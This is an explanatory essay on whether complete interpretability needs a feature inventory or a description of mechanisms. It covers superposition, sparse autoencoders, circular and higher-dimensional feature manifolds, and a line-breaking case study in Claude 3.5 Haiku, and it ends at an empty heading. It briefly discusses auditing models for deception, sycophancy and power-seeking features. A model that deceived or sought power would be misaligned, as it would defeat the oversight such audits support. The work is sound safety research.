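# Whether complete interpretability needs a feature inventory or a description of mechanisms

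## Enumerative safety and the meaning of a complete account

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. One of its older goals is a complete account of a network, meaning a description that omits nothing important and from which a reader could conclude that the network will not do certain things. Researchers disagree about what such a description should contain. Some would list everything the network represents, while others would describe the operations it carries out and regard the list as only part of the account or as a by-product. Much of the disagreement is about what "complete" means and whether a list of everything represented is well defined.

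### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. Each layer produces a vector of activations, often with thousands of entries, and the next layer uses its own weights to turn that vector into another.

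In a language model a single entry of the vector (a "neuron") rarely corresponds to one recognisable thing, so researchers look for features instead. The word has no agreed definition, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, acknowledge. Roughly, a feature is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the network represents internally, such as the text being in Arabic or the subject of the sentence being plural. The usual working assumption gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, write the activation vector h as a weighted sum:

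h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its strength on the current input. The activations are a sum of these directions weighted by their strengths, although the strengths may depend on the text in very complicated ways.

If the directions had to be perpendicular, a space could hold only as many features as it has dimensions. In superposition, a model represents more features than that by using directions that overlap a little. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space with directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative values to zero (ReLU) gives the correct readings of 2, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5,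 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features read at half their true strength. Overlap causes little error as long as features seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn superposition on their own. They trained a model to compress twenty features into five dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always active, the model kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The researchers expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometry would be the same.

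Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, limits how many features can be packed into a given number of dimensions. Recovering n features when at most k are active at once takes on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions. If each feature is active with probability p, then k is proportional to pn and the requirement becomes n·p·log(1/p). For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. At p = 0.001 the limit is about 145 features per dimension, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, so on these assumptions a list of features would be long but finite.

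A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations in order to find the directions without knowing them beforehand. In its common form it computes

f = ReLU(Eh + b),  ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

and training adjusts the matrix E, the offsets b and c, and the unit-length directions dᵢ to minimise, on average over very many activations,

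‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The squared term penalises the difference between the activation and its reconstruction ĥ. The λ term penalises activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. The researcher chooses λ and the number of directions n.

The three directions from before can serve as a small dictionary, with both offsets at zero. For the activation (2, 0.3), if the rows of E equal the directions, the code is f = (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (2, 0), which leaves (0, 0.3) unexplained. A different encoder could output 2.17 of d₁ and 0.35 of d₂, which reproduces the activation exactly but uses a second active feature. The exact description has the lower loss when λ = 0.1 (0.25 against 0.29) but the higher loss when λ = 0.3 (0.76 against 0.69). The number of features the same activation contains therefore depends on the choice of λ.

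Early results with the method were encouraging. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder had recovered features almost identical to those they had planted in artificial data. But their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. A year later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

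### The proposal of 2022 and its footnote

Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and they thought it unclear how one might show this. Testing alone cannot show it, because a tester tries only some inputs, while the claim covers all of them, including kinds that nobody has thought of. Olah (2023) made the same point about machine learning in general in *Interpretability Dreams*. The field normally deals with averages over a known distribution of inputs, but a promise that a model will never lie concerns the worst case outside that distribution.

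Enumerative safety is a proposal to check every feature of a network, since nobody can check every input. If a finite set of features makes up everything the network computes, then checking every feature is, in a sense, checking everything the network can do. The hope is to derive "for every input, the model does not do B" from "every feature on the list has property P". Elhage and colleagues described this as a universal quantifier over the basic units of the network's computation. Their paper credits Nelson Elhage with seeing the approach's potential importance and Dario Amodei with developing it. The approach would support claims that a known kind of harm is absent. It would also help with "unknown unknowns", because anyone who read the whole list would see the unexpected features as well as the expected ones.

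Superposition is the obstacle to listing a network's features. Without superposition, if each feature lined up with a neuron, listing the neurons would list the features. Even if neurons had no special status, one could find a feature's direction, subtract it from the activations and go on to the next. When directions overlap, however, subtracting one also removes part of the others. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that makes the features enumerable a "solution to superposition". They added that an account fitted to a narrow range of inputs would not be enough, because statements about safety have to hold across the full distribution and beyond it.

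A footnote to the same passage heavily qualifies the idea. An exhaustive list of features makes it easy to say that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, but the authors did not think this was quite the right statement. A model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour. It could hardly follow the plot of a spy novel, or recognise a request for help with fraud, without some representation of deceit. The authors hoped instead to be able to say that all such features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z", where a circuit is a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out part of the computation.

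Enumerative safety has needed facts about mechanisms from the start. The inventory lists the features to check, but the property being checked concerns what those features do. Checking it requires knowing every route by which a deception feature can influence the output. It also requires some assurance about whatever part of the activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct, since the network computes with that part too. Researchers can rule out a harmful circuit only after specifying it, which they can't do for a harm nobody foresaw. For unforeseen harms, the method relies on a reader noticing that an entry in the inventory looks odd.

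Anthropic's researchers ran into the same limit with a much larger inventory. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes their 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power seeking and dangerous information. It warns that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. It also says that a satisfactory analysis would probably involve the features' circuits, and that the work does not show the features to be useful for safety. The textbook chapter *Critiques of Interpretability* adds that the risk often comes from high-level behaviours, which a search for individually dangerous components can miss.

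### Three meanings of "complete"

People who call an account of a network complete may mean any of these:

1. Every item that the network represents is on the list. A single represented item that the list lacks refutes the claim.
2. The account reproduces all of the network's behaviour. Put in the network's place, it gives the same output on every input.
3. The account explains all of the computation. For each intermediate quantity and for the output, it states how the network's own weights produce it from what came before.

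An account can be complete in one of these senses but not in another, and the senses are easy to confuse. A second copy of the network, for example, reproduces all of its behaviour without explaining any of it. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, gives a less trivial example. One can predict a calculator's answers from the rules of arithmetic, although its internal workings may look quite different.

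A complete list of features can likewise fail to explain the computation. The same essay asks how well "with an Arabic feature" explains how a model recognises Arabic. The feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar. The label fits both mechanisms, though they are very different and the second is much harder to explain.

The essay's most damaging example for the inventory is a computation that can be explained but has no item to list. AlphaZero, a chess program, chooses its moves partly by searching through long sequences of possible continuations. It may choose one move over another because of the search result, without representing the reason anywhere inside the program. The author, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit. Enumerative safety in its strong form assumes that a network can compute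 only with what it represents explicitly, and planning towards a goal is the kind of behaviour that might break this assumption. The author would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible. It counts against exhaustive guarantees, but not against using features to find instances of worrying behaviour, which the author accepts.

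The interpretability company Goodfire also distinguishes representation, computation and behaviour, and it holds that nobody can fully understand the computation without the representations. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026) compares the attempt to working out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are. That seems right, but it shows only that explaining a computation requires some knowledge of representations. It does not show that an exhaustive list of them would be sufficient, or that there is a single such list.

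### When an inventory is well-posed

Mathematicians, following Jacques Hadamard, call a problem well-posed when a solution exists, is unique, and changes only a little when the data or settings change a little. For a feature inventory, the data are the activations, the settings include λ and the dictionary size, and the solution is the list of features. Two lists that differ only in order count as the same.

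Without further restrictions, the existence condition is too easy to satisfy. A wide enough dictionary can give each data point its own entry. Such a list reconstructs everything with one active entry at a time, but it is worthless because it only memorises the data. The problem therefore needs a requirement that rules out memorising, and whether a list exists depends on which requirement one picks.

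*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives a simple case in which the feature inventory is not unique. Imagine a model that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. The natural inventory has six entries, one for each colour and each shape. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the training objective can favour the larger one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of unit length, the sparsity penalty for a red circle is 2λ in the six-entry dictionary, which uses two features at strength 1, and 1.41λ in the nine-entry dictionary, which uses one feature at strength √2. The choice of dictionary would matter to an auditor. If blue triangles never occurred in the data, the larger dictionary may have no entry for them, while the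 smaller one covers them through "blue" and "triangle".

The small example with λ already showed that a description can be unstable, switching from two active features to one. Sharkey and colleagues report that the entries an SAE learns depend on its training data, although the list is supposed to describe the model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay history of the field, says that different teams mapping the same AI reported different results, but it carries less weight as a secondhand account. In a toy experiment by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, the method did find the planted features, but the experimenters had built the data from a fixed set of directions, so a correct list was guaranteed to exist. It is still unknown whether one exists in a real model, and the question becomes harder if the values of a concept lie along a curve.

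Some safety claims could hold even if more than one feature list is acceptable. If no acceptable list included anything resembling deception that feeds a given circuit, it would hardly matter which one an auditor used, though someone would have to show that this was true of every acceptable list.

### Who wants which kind of account

The plan to list directions runs from the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues through Anthropic's work on SAEs. Even Olah, a proponent who helped write that paper, described the hope of enumerating a complete set of features as "vague" and "highly speculative".

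Goodfire's geometry group would list manifolds, the curved shapes along which a model arranges related values such as the months of the year. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* concedes that finding these shapes is "only half the battle", because understanding the model also requires knowing how the network operates on them.

Others want to decompose the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's parameters into simple parts, few of which matter on any one input, and treat those parts as candidates for the model's mechanisms. Braun and Sharkey had recovered planted features with a sparse autoencoder a few years earlier. Goodfire published the paper two days before its essay on geometry, so the company is backing two different answers.

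*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, sets the goal of describing a network's algorithms by completely specifying its computation, perhaps as pseudocode.

Some researchers have given up on completeness. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team now picks problems on which it can measure progress with today's models.

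## A circle in activation space: how long is the list of features?

The model of coloured shapes had two acceptable inventories, one with six entries and one with nine. Choosing an inventory is harder when a model arranges the values of a concept along a curve, because a researcher can always make the reconstruction more accurate by adding directions to the list, and no length is obviously the right one.

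### Days of the week

Several language models place the days of the week on a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) wanted to show that such a circle is a single feature rather than two ordinary features plotted against each other, so they needed a definition that distinguishes the two cases.

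They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- a carries no information about b, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place name might behave like this.
- a and b are never active together. "Breed of dog" works this way if each breed has its own axis, since a word that names a poodle does not also name a beagle.

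A feature is irreducible, and counts as one item, if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent or makes only one of them non-zero at a time. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first equals 1 the second must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, since a circle looks the same from every angle. Both coordinates are also non-zero together at almost every point.

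Real data never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how far a feature was from meeting them. They searched for candidates by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder by the angles between them and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, a small, early language model, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

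None of this shows that a model uses the circle. To test that, the researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then fitted a map from the activation on the day word to a circle, replaced the position on the circle with that of a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. If the model uses the circle to compute its answer, the answer should now be the one for the new day. In the early layers, this intervention changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The researchers also tried positions off the circle and found that Mistral used the angle to determine the day.

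They also repeated the experiment with the plane found by the sparse autoencoder and compared it with the circle fitted directly to the prompts. The score was the average gap between the old answer and the new one, and a negative score meant that the model now favored the new answer. In the layer where both had been found, the autoencoder's plane did slightly worse than the fitted circle (−2.01 against −2.58). Two layers earlier, the plane still worked (−2.32), but the fitted circle had no effect (0.03).

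This is good evidence that the circle is enough to encode the day of the week within one family of prompts, but weaker evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour, because the experiment averages away everything else. GPT-2 has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 day questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly. This makes a feature inventory harder to audit, because an entry for "day of the week" would look much the same in a model that can do the arithmetic and in one that can't.

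Seven directions, one for each day, would cover the days exactly. The list becomes a problem when the model also uses the points on the circle between the days, as Mistral seems to. It places "very early on Monday" towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

### How many directions cover a circle?

Suppose that activations fall anywhere on a circle of radius 1, equally often. A dictionary has N evenly spaced directions, and only one of them may be active at a time, with whatever coefficient fits best. If a point lies at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best coefficient is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The angle φ varies evenly between −π/N and π/N, so the mean squared error is

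(N/2π) ∫ sin²φ dφ = 1/2 − sin(2π/N)/(4π/N).

| Directions (N) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.0032 |
| 64 | 0.0008 |

Since every activation has length 1, these errors are also fractions of the total. Doubling the list cuts the error to about a quarter. The error falls below 1% with 19 directions and below 0.01% with 182, but no finite N brings it to zero.

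The two numbers cos θ and sin θ describe every point on the circle exactly, so two directions are enough if their coefficients may be negative. In a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU, which rules out negative coefficients, four directions are enough (the two axes and their opposites), with at most two active at once. The list is infinite only if no more than one direction may be active at each point.

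The sparsity penalty pushes a dictionary towards that rule. With the four-direction description, the coefficients add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 1.27. At λ = 0.1 the loss is therefore 0.127, all of it from the penalty. With sixteen directions and one active at a time, the error is 0.013 and the penalty is 0.099, so the longer list has a lower total loss, 0.112, even though it is inexact.

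That list isn't unique either. Turning all sixteen directions by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, so there are infinitely many equally good lists. The list is also unstable, because allowing a seventeenth direction changes the best spacing, and at most one of the old directions can stay where it was.

### When a curve uses up the dictionary

A dictionary has a limited number of entries, so those used for a common curve are not available for rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models the training of a sparse autoencoder as the allocation of N entries among features. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ entries, which leave a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ). The allocation minimises the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ).

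If every feature is a single direction, one entry is enough for each, and a dictionary with N entries finds the N most common features. A manifold can keep taking up more entries, because each one lowers the loss a little further. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β, where n is the number of entries used on it. When β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. When β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of entries that find new features shrinks as the dictionary grows. In their simulation with α = 0.5 and β far below α, where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million entries found 3 million features.

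By this criterion the circle is harmless, since its error falls roughly as N^−2, so β is about 2. Higher-dimensional shapes are more of a problem. Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on hollow spheres of various dimensions and measured a β of only about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. For some spheres, the loss was still falling after the autoencoder had used ten thousand entries.

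The result changed when the points could also vary in distance from the centre. The loss then levelled off after about two entries per dimension, which suggests that the dictionaries had learned a set of axes and their opposites, as in the exact description of the circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against their own worry, because features in real models do vary in intensity. The circles of days and months found by Engels and colleagues also vary in radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

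Researchers don't yet know whether real dictionaries waste entries in this way. Heavy tiling should leave many entries pointing in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such entries in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a language model. They found more in a dictionary for InceptionV1, an older image classifier, but those could be duplicates rather than signs of tiling.

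### Capture, tiling and dilution

If dictionaries did settle on axes, each manifold would have its own small group of entries and the inventory could list the groups. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined whether this happens. They assume that an activation is an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

Each mᵢ is a point on some manifold, and only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. An ordinary one-directional feature is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a working model and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

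In their terms, a dictionary captures a manifold if one fixed group of directions reconstructs every point on it to within a given error. The group can have at most k directions, where k is the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold (two for a circle, three for a sphere). A dictionary tiles a manifold if different directions reconstruct different stretches of it. Tiling comes in two forms. In shattering, each stretch has its own direction, as in the sixteen-direction list. In dilution, several overlapping directions are active at every point, and the whole group is much larger than k.

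Bhalla and colleagues prove that three conditions guarantee capture. The dictionary must contain k directions that span exactly the right flat space, and its reconstruction error on the manifold must be low. The dot product of any two of its directions must also stay below 1/(2k−1), which limits how much they overlap. For a circle the bound is 1/3, so any two directions must be more than 70.5 degrees apart.

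These are strong assumptions. Neighbours in the sixteen-direction list are only 22.5 degrees apart, so the theorem does not apply to a dictionary that has already begun to tile the circle. It also assumes that training has found the right k directions, and whether training does so is much of what we want to know. Finally, the guarantee is for an idealised procedure that picks the active directions one at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes all its coefficients in a single pass.

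To see what training does in practice, the researchers built artificial data from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained dictionaries of 512 directions, varying how many could be active at once from 3 to 25. The dictionaries captured the manifolds best when about four directions could be active. When fewer could be active, each manifold was split among unrelated groups of directions, and when many more could be, the manifolds became diluted. Even the best capture must have been partial, since each data point combined four shapes and most of the shapes need at least two coordinates.

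The results were less tidy for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer and checked how much of each known manifold a limited group of directions could reconstruct. The reconstruction kept improving well past k directions, as dilution would produce. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some entries that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Someone reading that part of the inventory would find "years ending in 7" and "the 1950s" but no entry for the year.

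One can try to put the pieces back together afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each entry is on or off (sᵢ = ±1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The terms hᵢ account for how often each entry is active on its own. The couplings Jᵢⱼ measure how strongly two entries activate together, or exclude each other, after controlling for all the other entries. A captured manifold gives positive couplings, a shattered one gives negative couplings, and a diluted one gives a mixture. Two entries with a strong coupling of either sign probably belong to the same manifold.

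In Llama, this method recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. It separated manifolds better than Engels and colleagues' approach of grouping entries by the angles between them, but the comparison used only three entries from each of three manifolds. Dilution, which the real dictionaries showed, is also the hardest case for the method because mixed couplings do not form clear groups. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call such regrouping a workaround.

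### What the labels miss

A manifold of rhymes in a language model shows why the regrouping matters. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" near one end, through "car", to "wire" near the other. It also lists the 23 dictionary entries that reconstruct the curve, with their automatically generated labels. Many of the labels concern spelling, such as words that begin with "Hor", "Mor" or "Por". Others concern human evolution, the names of parties in legal opinions, or the sides of triangles, but none of the 23 mentions sound or rhyme.

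An auditor who searched the list for "rhyme" would conclude that the model has no such concept. Reading all 23 entries would hardly help, because nothing in the labels suggests that they belong together. This may be partly because the labelling system described each entry on its own. Goodfire also chose the example to make its point, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. Still, the failure is a problem for enumerative safety, which relies on readers to spot unforeseen harms. Each entry looks unremarkable by itself, so a reader would find the concept only by reading the right group together.

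One reply is that a dictionary must preserve the geometry of the activations if it reconstructs them well, since anyone can rebuild the curve from the active entries and their coefficients. Bhalla and colleagues make this point themselves, and argue that the question is whether the dictionary organises the geometry usefully. They also argue that many complaints about sparse autoencoders come from reading entries one at a time.

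The reply is correct that the dictionary preserves the geometry, but that does little to show that the dictionary is an inventory of features. The raw activations preserve the geometry too, and nobody would call them a list of features. The reply also applies only to what the dictionary reconstructs. The dictionaries in the main experiments explained between 85 and 96 per cent of the variance in the activations, averaged over all kinds of text, so a curve for a rare concept could lie mostly in the unexplained part.

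### Listing shapes instead of directions

The obvious repair is to make each entry a shape. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but each entry is a block of b directions with its own list of b coefficients. The simplest version works as follows:

1. A linear map turns the activation into coefficients for all the blocks.
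2. For each block, the method computes the length of its list of coefficients.
3. It keeps the k blocks with the greatest lengths and sets the others to zero.
4. It adds up the directions in the remaining blocks, weighted by their coefficients, to reconstruct the activation.

An active block can use all of its coefficients freely, and they may be negative. A block with b = 2 can therefore represent the circle of weekdays exactly, as the vector (cos θ, sin θ). The vector's length indicates that a day is present, and its angle indicates which day. The choice of axes inside the block no longer matters, because rotating the axes and the coefficients together changes neither the reconstruction nor the length.

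Fel and colleagues also give a reason for penalising the number of active blocks. Suppose that each block is active with probability π, independently of the others, that its coefficients are then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V, and that the activation contains random noise of variance σ². The most probable explanation of an activation is then the one that minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π).

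In this derivation, the noise and the rarity of the features determine λ, so it is no longer an arbitrary choice. But nobody knows those quantities for a real network, and they presumably differ between features. In practice, the researcher still sets k, b and the number of blocks.

On artificial sums of known manifolds, three versions of the method recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each manifold with a single block. The best possible score was 99 per cent, and one entry of an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. Two rival methods also use multidimensional entries. SMixAE, by Francel, scored about 71 per cent. MFA, by Shafran and colleagues, scored 38 per cent because it assumes that each activation comes from one component and so cannot represent a sum of several. Small changes inspired by block sparsity raised these two scores to 85 and 88 per cent.

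The comparison favours the block-sparse featurizer because the artificial data follow its assumptions. The researchers who proposed it also ran the tests of its rivals. The objection to MFA still seems sound. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result about dictionaries whose entries are points instead of directions. The points have to cover every combination of positions on manifolds that occur together. If one circle needs 16 points, two circles that vary independently need 256.

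Real activations have no known answer to compare with, so Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation. The count covers which blocks are active, their coefficients, the part left unexplained and a share of the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits in specifying what is active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits, compared with about 338 for choosing 30 single directions out of 30,000. On DINOv3, a large vision model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every setting tested, and the best block size was between two and four.

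Researchers must choose a level of accuracy before they can count the bits. Fel and colleagues added distortion to the activations until performance suffered on three tasks. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected as long as about 80 per cent of the variance remained, but depth estimation required 90 per cent. Setting a threshold this way is sensible for comparing methods, but it would be a poor choice for a safety inventory, because the discarded 20 per cent could matter for a task that nobody tested.

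The researchers then gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured how many it used. The average settled at about three. Fel, Kowal and Byun write in their summary, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that most concepts in the vision models appear to have two to four dimensions. These measurements use stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest dimension. Stable rank gives little weight to weak dimensions, so it can understate the true number.

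In InceptionV1, for example, earlier researchers had found a family of neurons that detect curves at different orientations, and sparse autoencoders had filled some gaps with more detectors. A single block covered all the orientations. Fel and colleagues found that as the curve in the image turns through 360 degrees, one part of the block's activation goes round once, another twice and a third three times, so the activation does not trace a plain circle. These parts hold 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. Each needs its own plane, so together they need at least six dimensions. If the variance is spread evenly within each plane, the stable rank is only about 3.4. The part that goes round twice also explains the old puzzle of why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

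DINOv3 had blocks for physical properties as well. The researchers rendered twelve objects while moving a simulated sun, and looked for blocks that changed with the light. One tracked the brightness of the scene and another the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. Because they controlled the sun, they could check the match directly. In SDXL, an image generator, they also changed the generated images by moving around inside a block.

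These results are encouraging, but they come from vision models, while the case for enumerative safety is mainly about language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language and video poorly, and they expect models that control robots to need their own variant, since those models' activations follow a path through time. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks with single directions in such models. Its discussion also shows that the grouping rule matters, because if a featurizer could select a block's coordinates separately, the block would reduce to ordinary one-dimensional features.

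### Items stored by magnitude

Some networks do not keep different features in different parts of the activation space, although a list of shapes relies on this separation. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read a sequence one item at a time and then repeat it. The smallest networks stored the item at each position at a different magnitude, like the layers of an onion, rather than in a separate subspace.

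A simplified version shows how this can work. Let item A have the direction (1, 0) and item B the direction (0, 1). Store the first item at strength 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The larger coordinate gives the first item, A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), whose larger coordinate gives the second item, B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the third item, A. Changing the second item from B to A would produce (1.11, 0), which lies in the same plane.

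No direction or plane represents "the second item", so neither a dictionary with the two directions A and B nor a single two-dimensional block has an entry for it, although both reconstruct the activation perfectly. A dictionary could instead list every possible activation as a separate point, but three places and two items would require eight points, and the number doubles with each further place. The short description is the rule for reading the code, and that rule is a mechanism.

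Csordás and colleagues supported their account by intervention, learning a scale for each position and using it to predict and replace the stored items. In the smallest networks, this magnitude-based account was the only one that worked, whereas larger networks used separate linear representations. The result refutes the claim that networks always store features as directions or in separate subspaces. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, which have far more room to store items separately, as the larger networks in these experiments did.

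### What remains ill-posed

A finite list of directions can cover a circle once someone chooses an error tolerance and a rule for combining directions, so the objection that no such list exists is easy to overstate. If only one direction may be active at a time, no finite list covers the circle exactly, but nineteen directions are enough if a researcher accepts an error of one per cent. If two may be active together, four directions cover it exactly. The network does not determine which tolerance or rule to use.

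The complaints about uniqueness and stability are stronger. We can rotate the sixteen directions of a tiling to any angle, and we can do the same with the two axes of the exact description, so even the shortest list of directions is arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues found results consistent with this when they compared real dictionaries from different sparse autoencoders. Individual entries matched poorly, but the dictionaries agreed closely on the geometry of a particular manifold.

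That agreement is the best argument for listing manifolds, since a list of shapes does not depend on where the axes point. But the researchers had chosen the manifolds beforehand, using prompts about days, colours, temperatures and the like, so they showed only that different dictionaries preserve the same known shapes. This does not show that two independent searches would produce the same list of shapes, which a complete inventory would require. Engels and colleagues were unsure whether they had found so few interpretable multidimensional features because their method had missed them, because most had more than two dimensions, or because there were few to find.

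Even with perfect data, people could disagree about where one shape ends and the next begins. If latitude and longitude vary independently, for example, the definition used by Engels and colleagues makes them two features. A block-sparse featurizer would tend to put them in one block, because it favors fewer active blocks and any place name that has a latitude also has a longitude. Both lists describe the activations equally well. Moving from directions to manifolds therefore leaves part of the uniqueness problem unsolved, and the list still depends on settings such as the block size. If later layers of the network use latitude without longitude, that would be a reason to list them separately, but it is a fact about the computation that no amount of data on the activations alone would reveal.

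## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku: one computation described by features and by manifolds

Activations alone cannot show how a network uses the shapes in them, so it helps to have a case where researchers also traced the computation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). They described a single computation both as connections between dictionary features and as operations on curves.

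### Knowing when a line is full

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text must predict where each line ends. Unlike a person, the model can't see when a line is nearly full. It receives only tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words, and these numbers don't show how many characters each token has.

Suppose the lines of a text are at most 50 characters wide and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the text were about element 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length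 of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues made test texts by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and putting them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### The computation as connected features

The researchers began with a dictionary of ten million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For the aluminum prompt they drew an attribution graph, which traces how the active features raise or lower one another's activity and affect the output. Features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line activate features for the distance to the edge. The distance features and a feature for the planned word "aluminum" together activate a feature that makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. This last feature influenced the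 output more than any other in the graph.

To find the rest of the features that track position, the researchers averaged every feature's activity at each character count. Ten features' activity rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. On the word "called", for example, the two active features cover roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. The ranges get wider further along the line. Similar sets of features track line width, which the model represents on the line-break token, and the number of characters remaining. Late in the network, some features become active only if the next word is too long for the remaining space, and others suppress the break when the word just fits.

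### The computation as geometry

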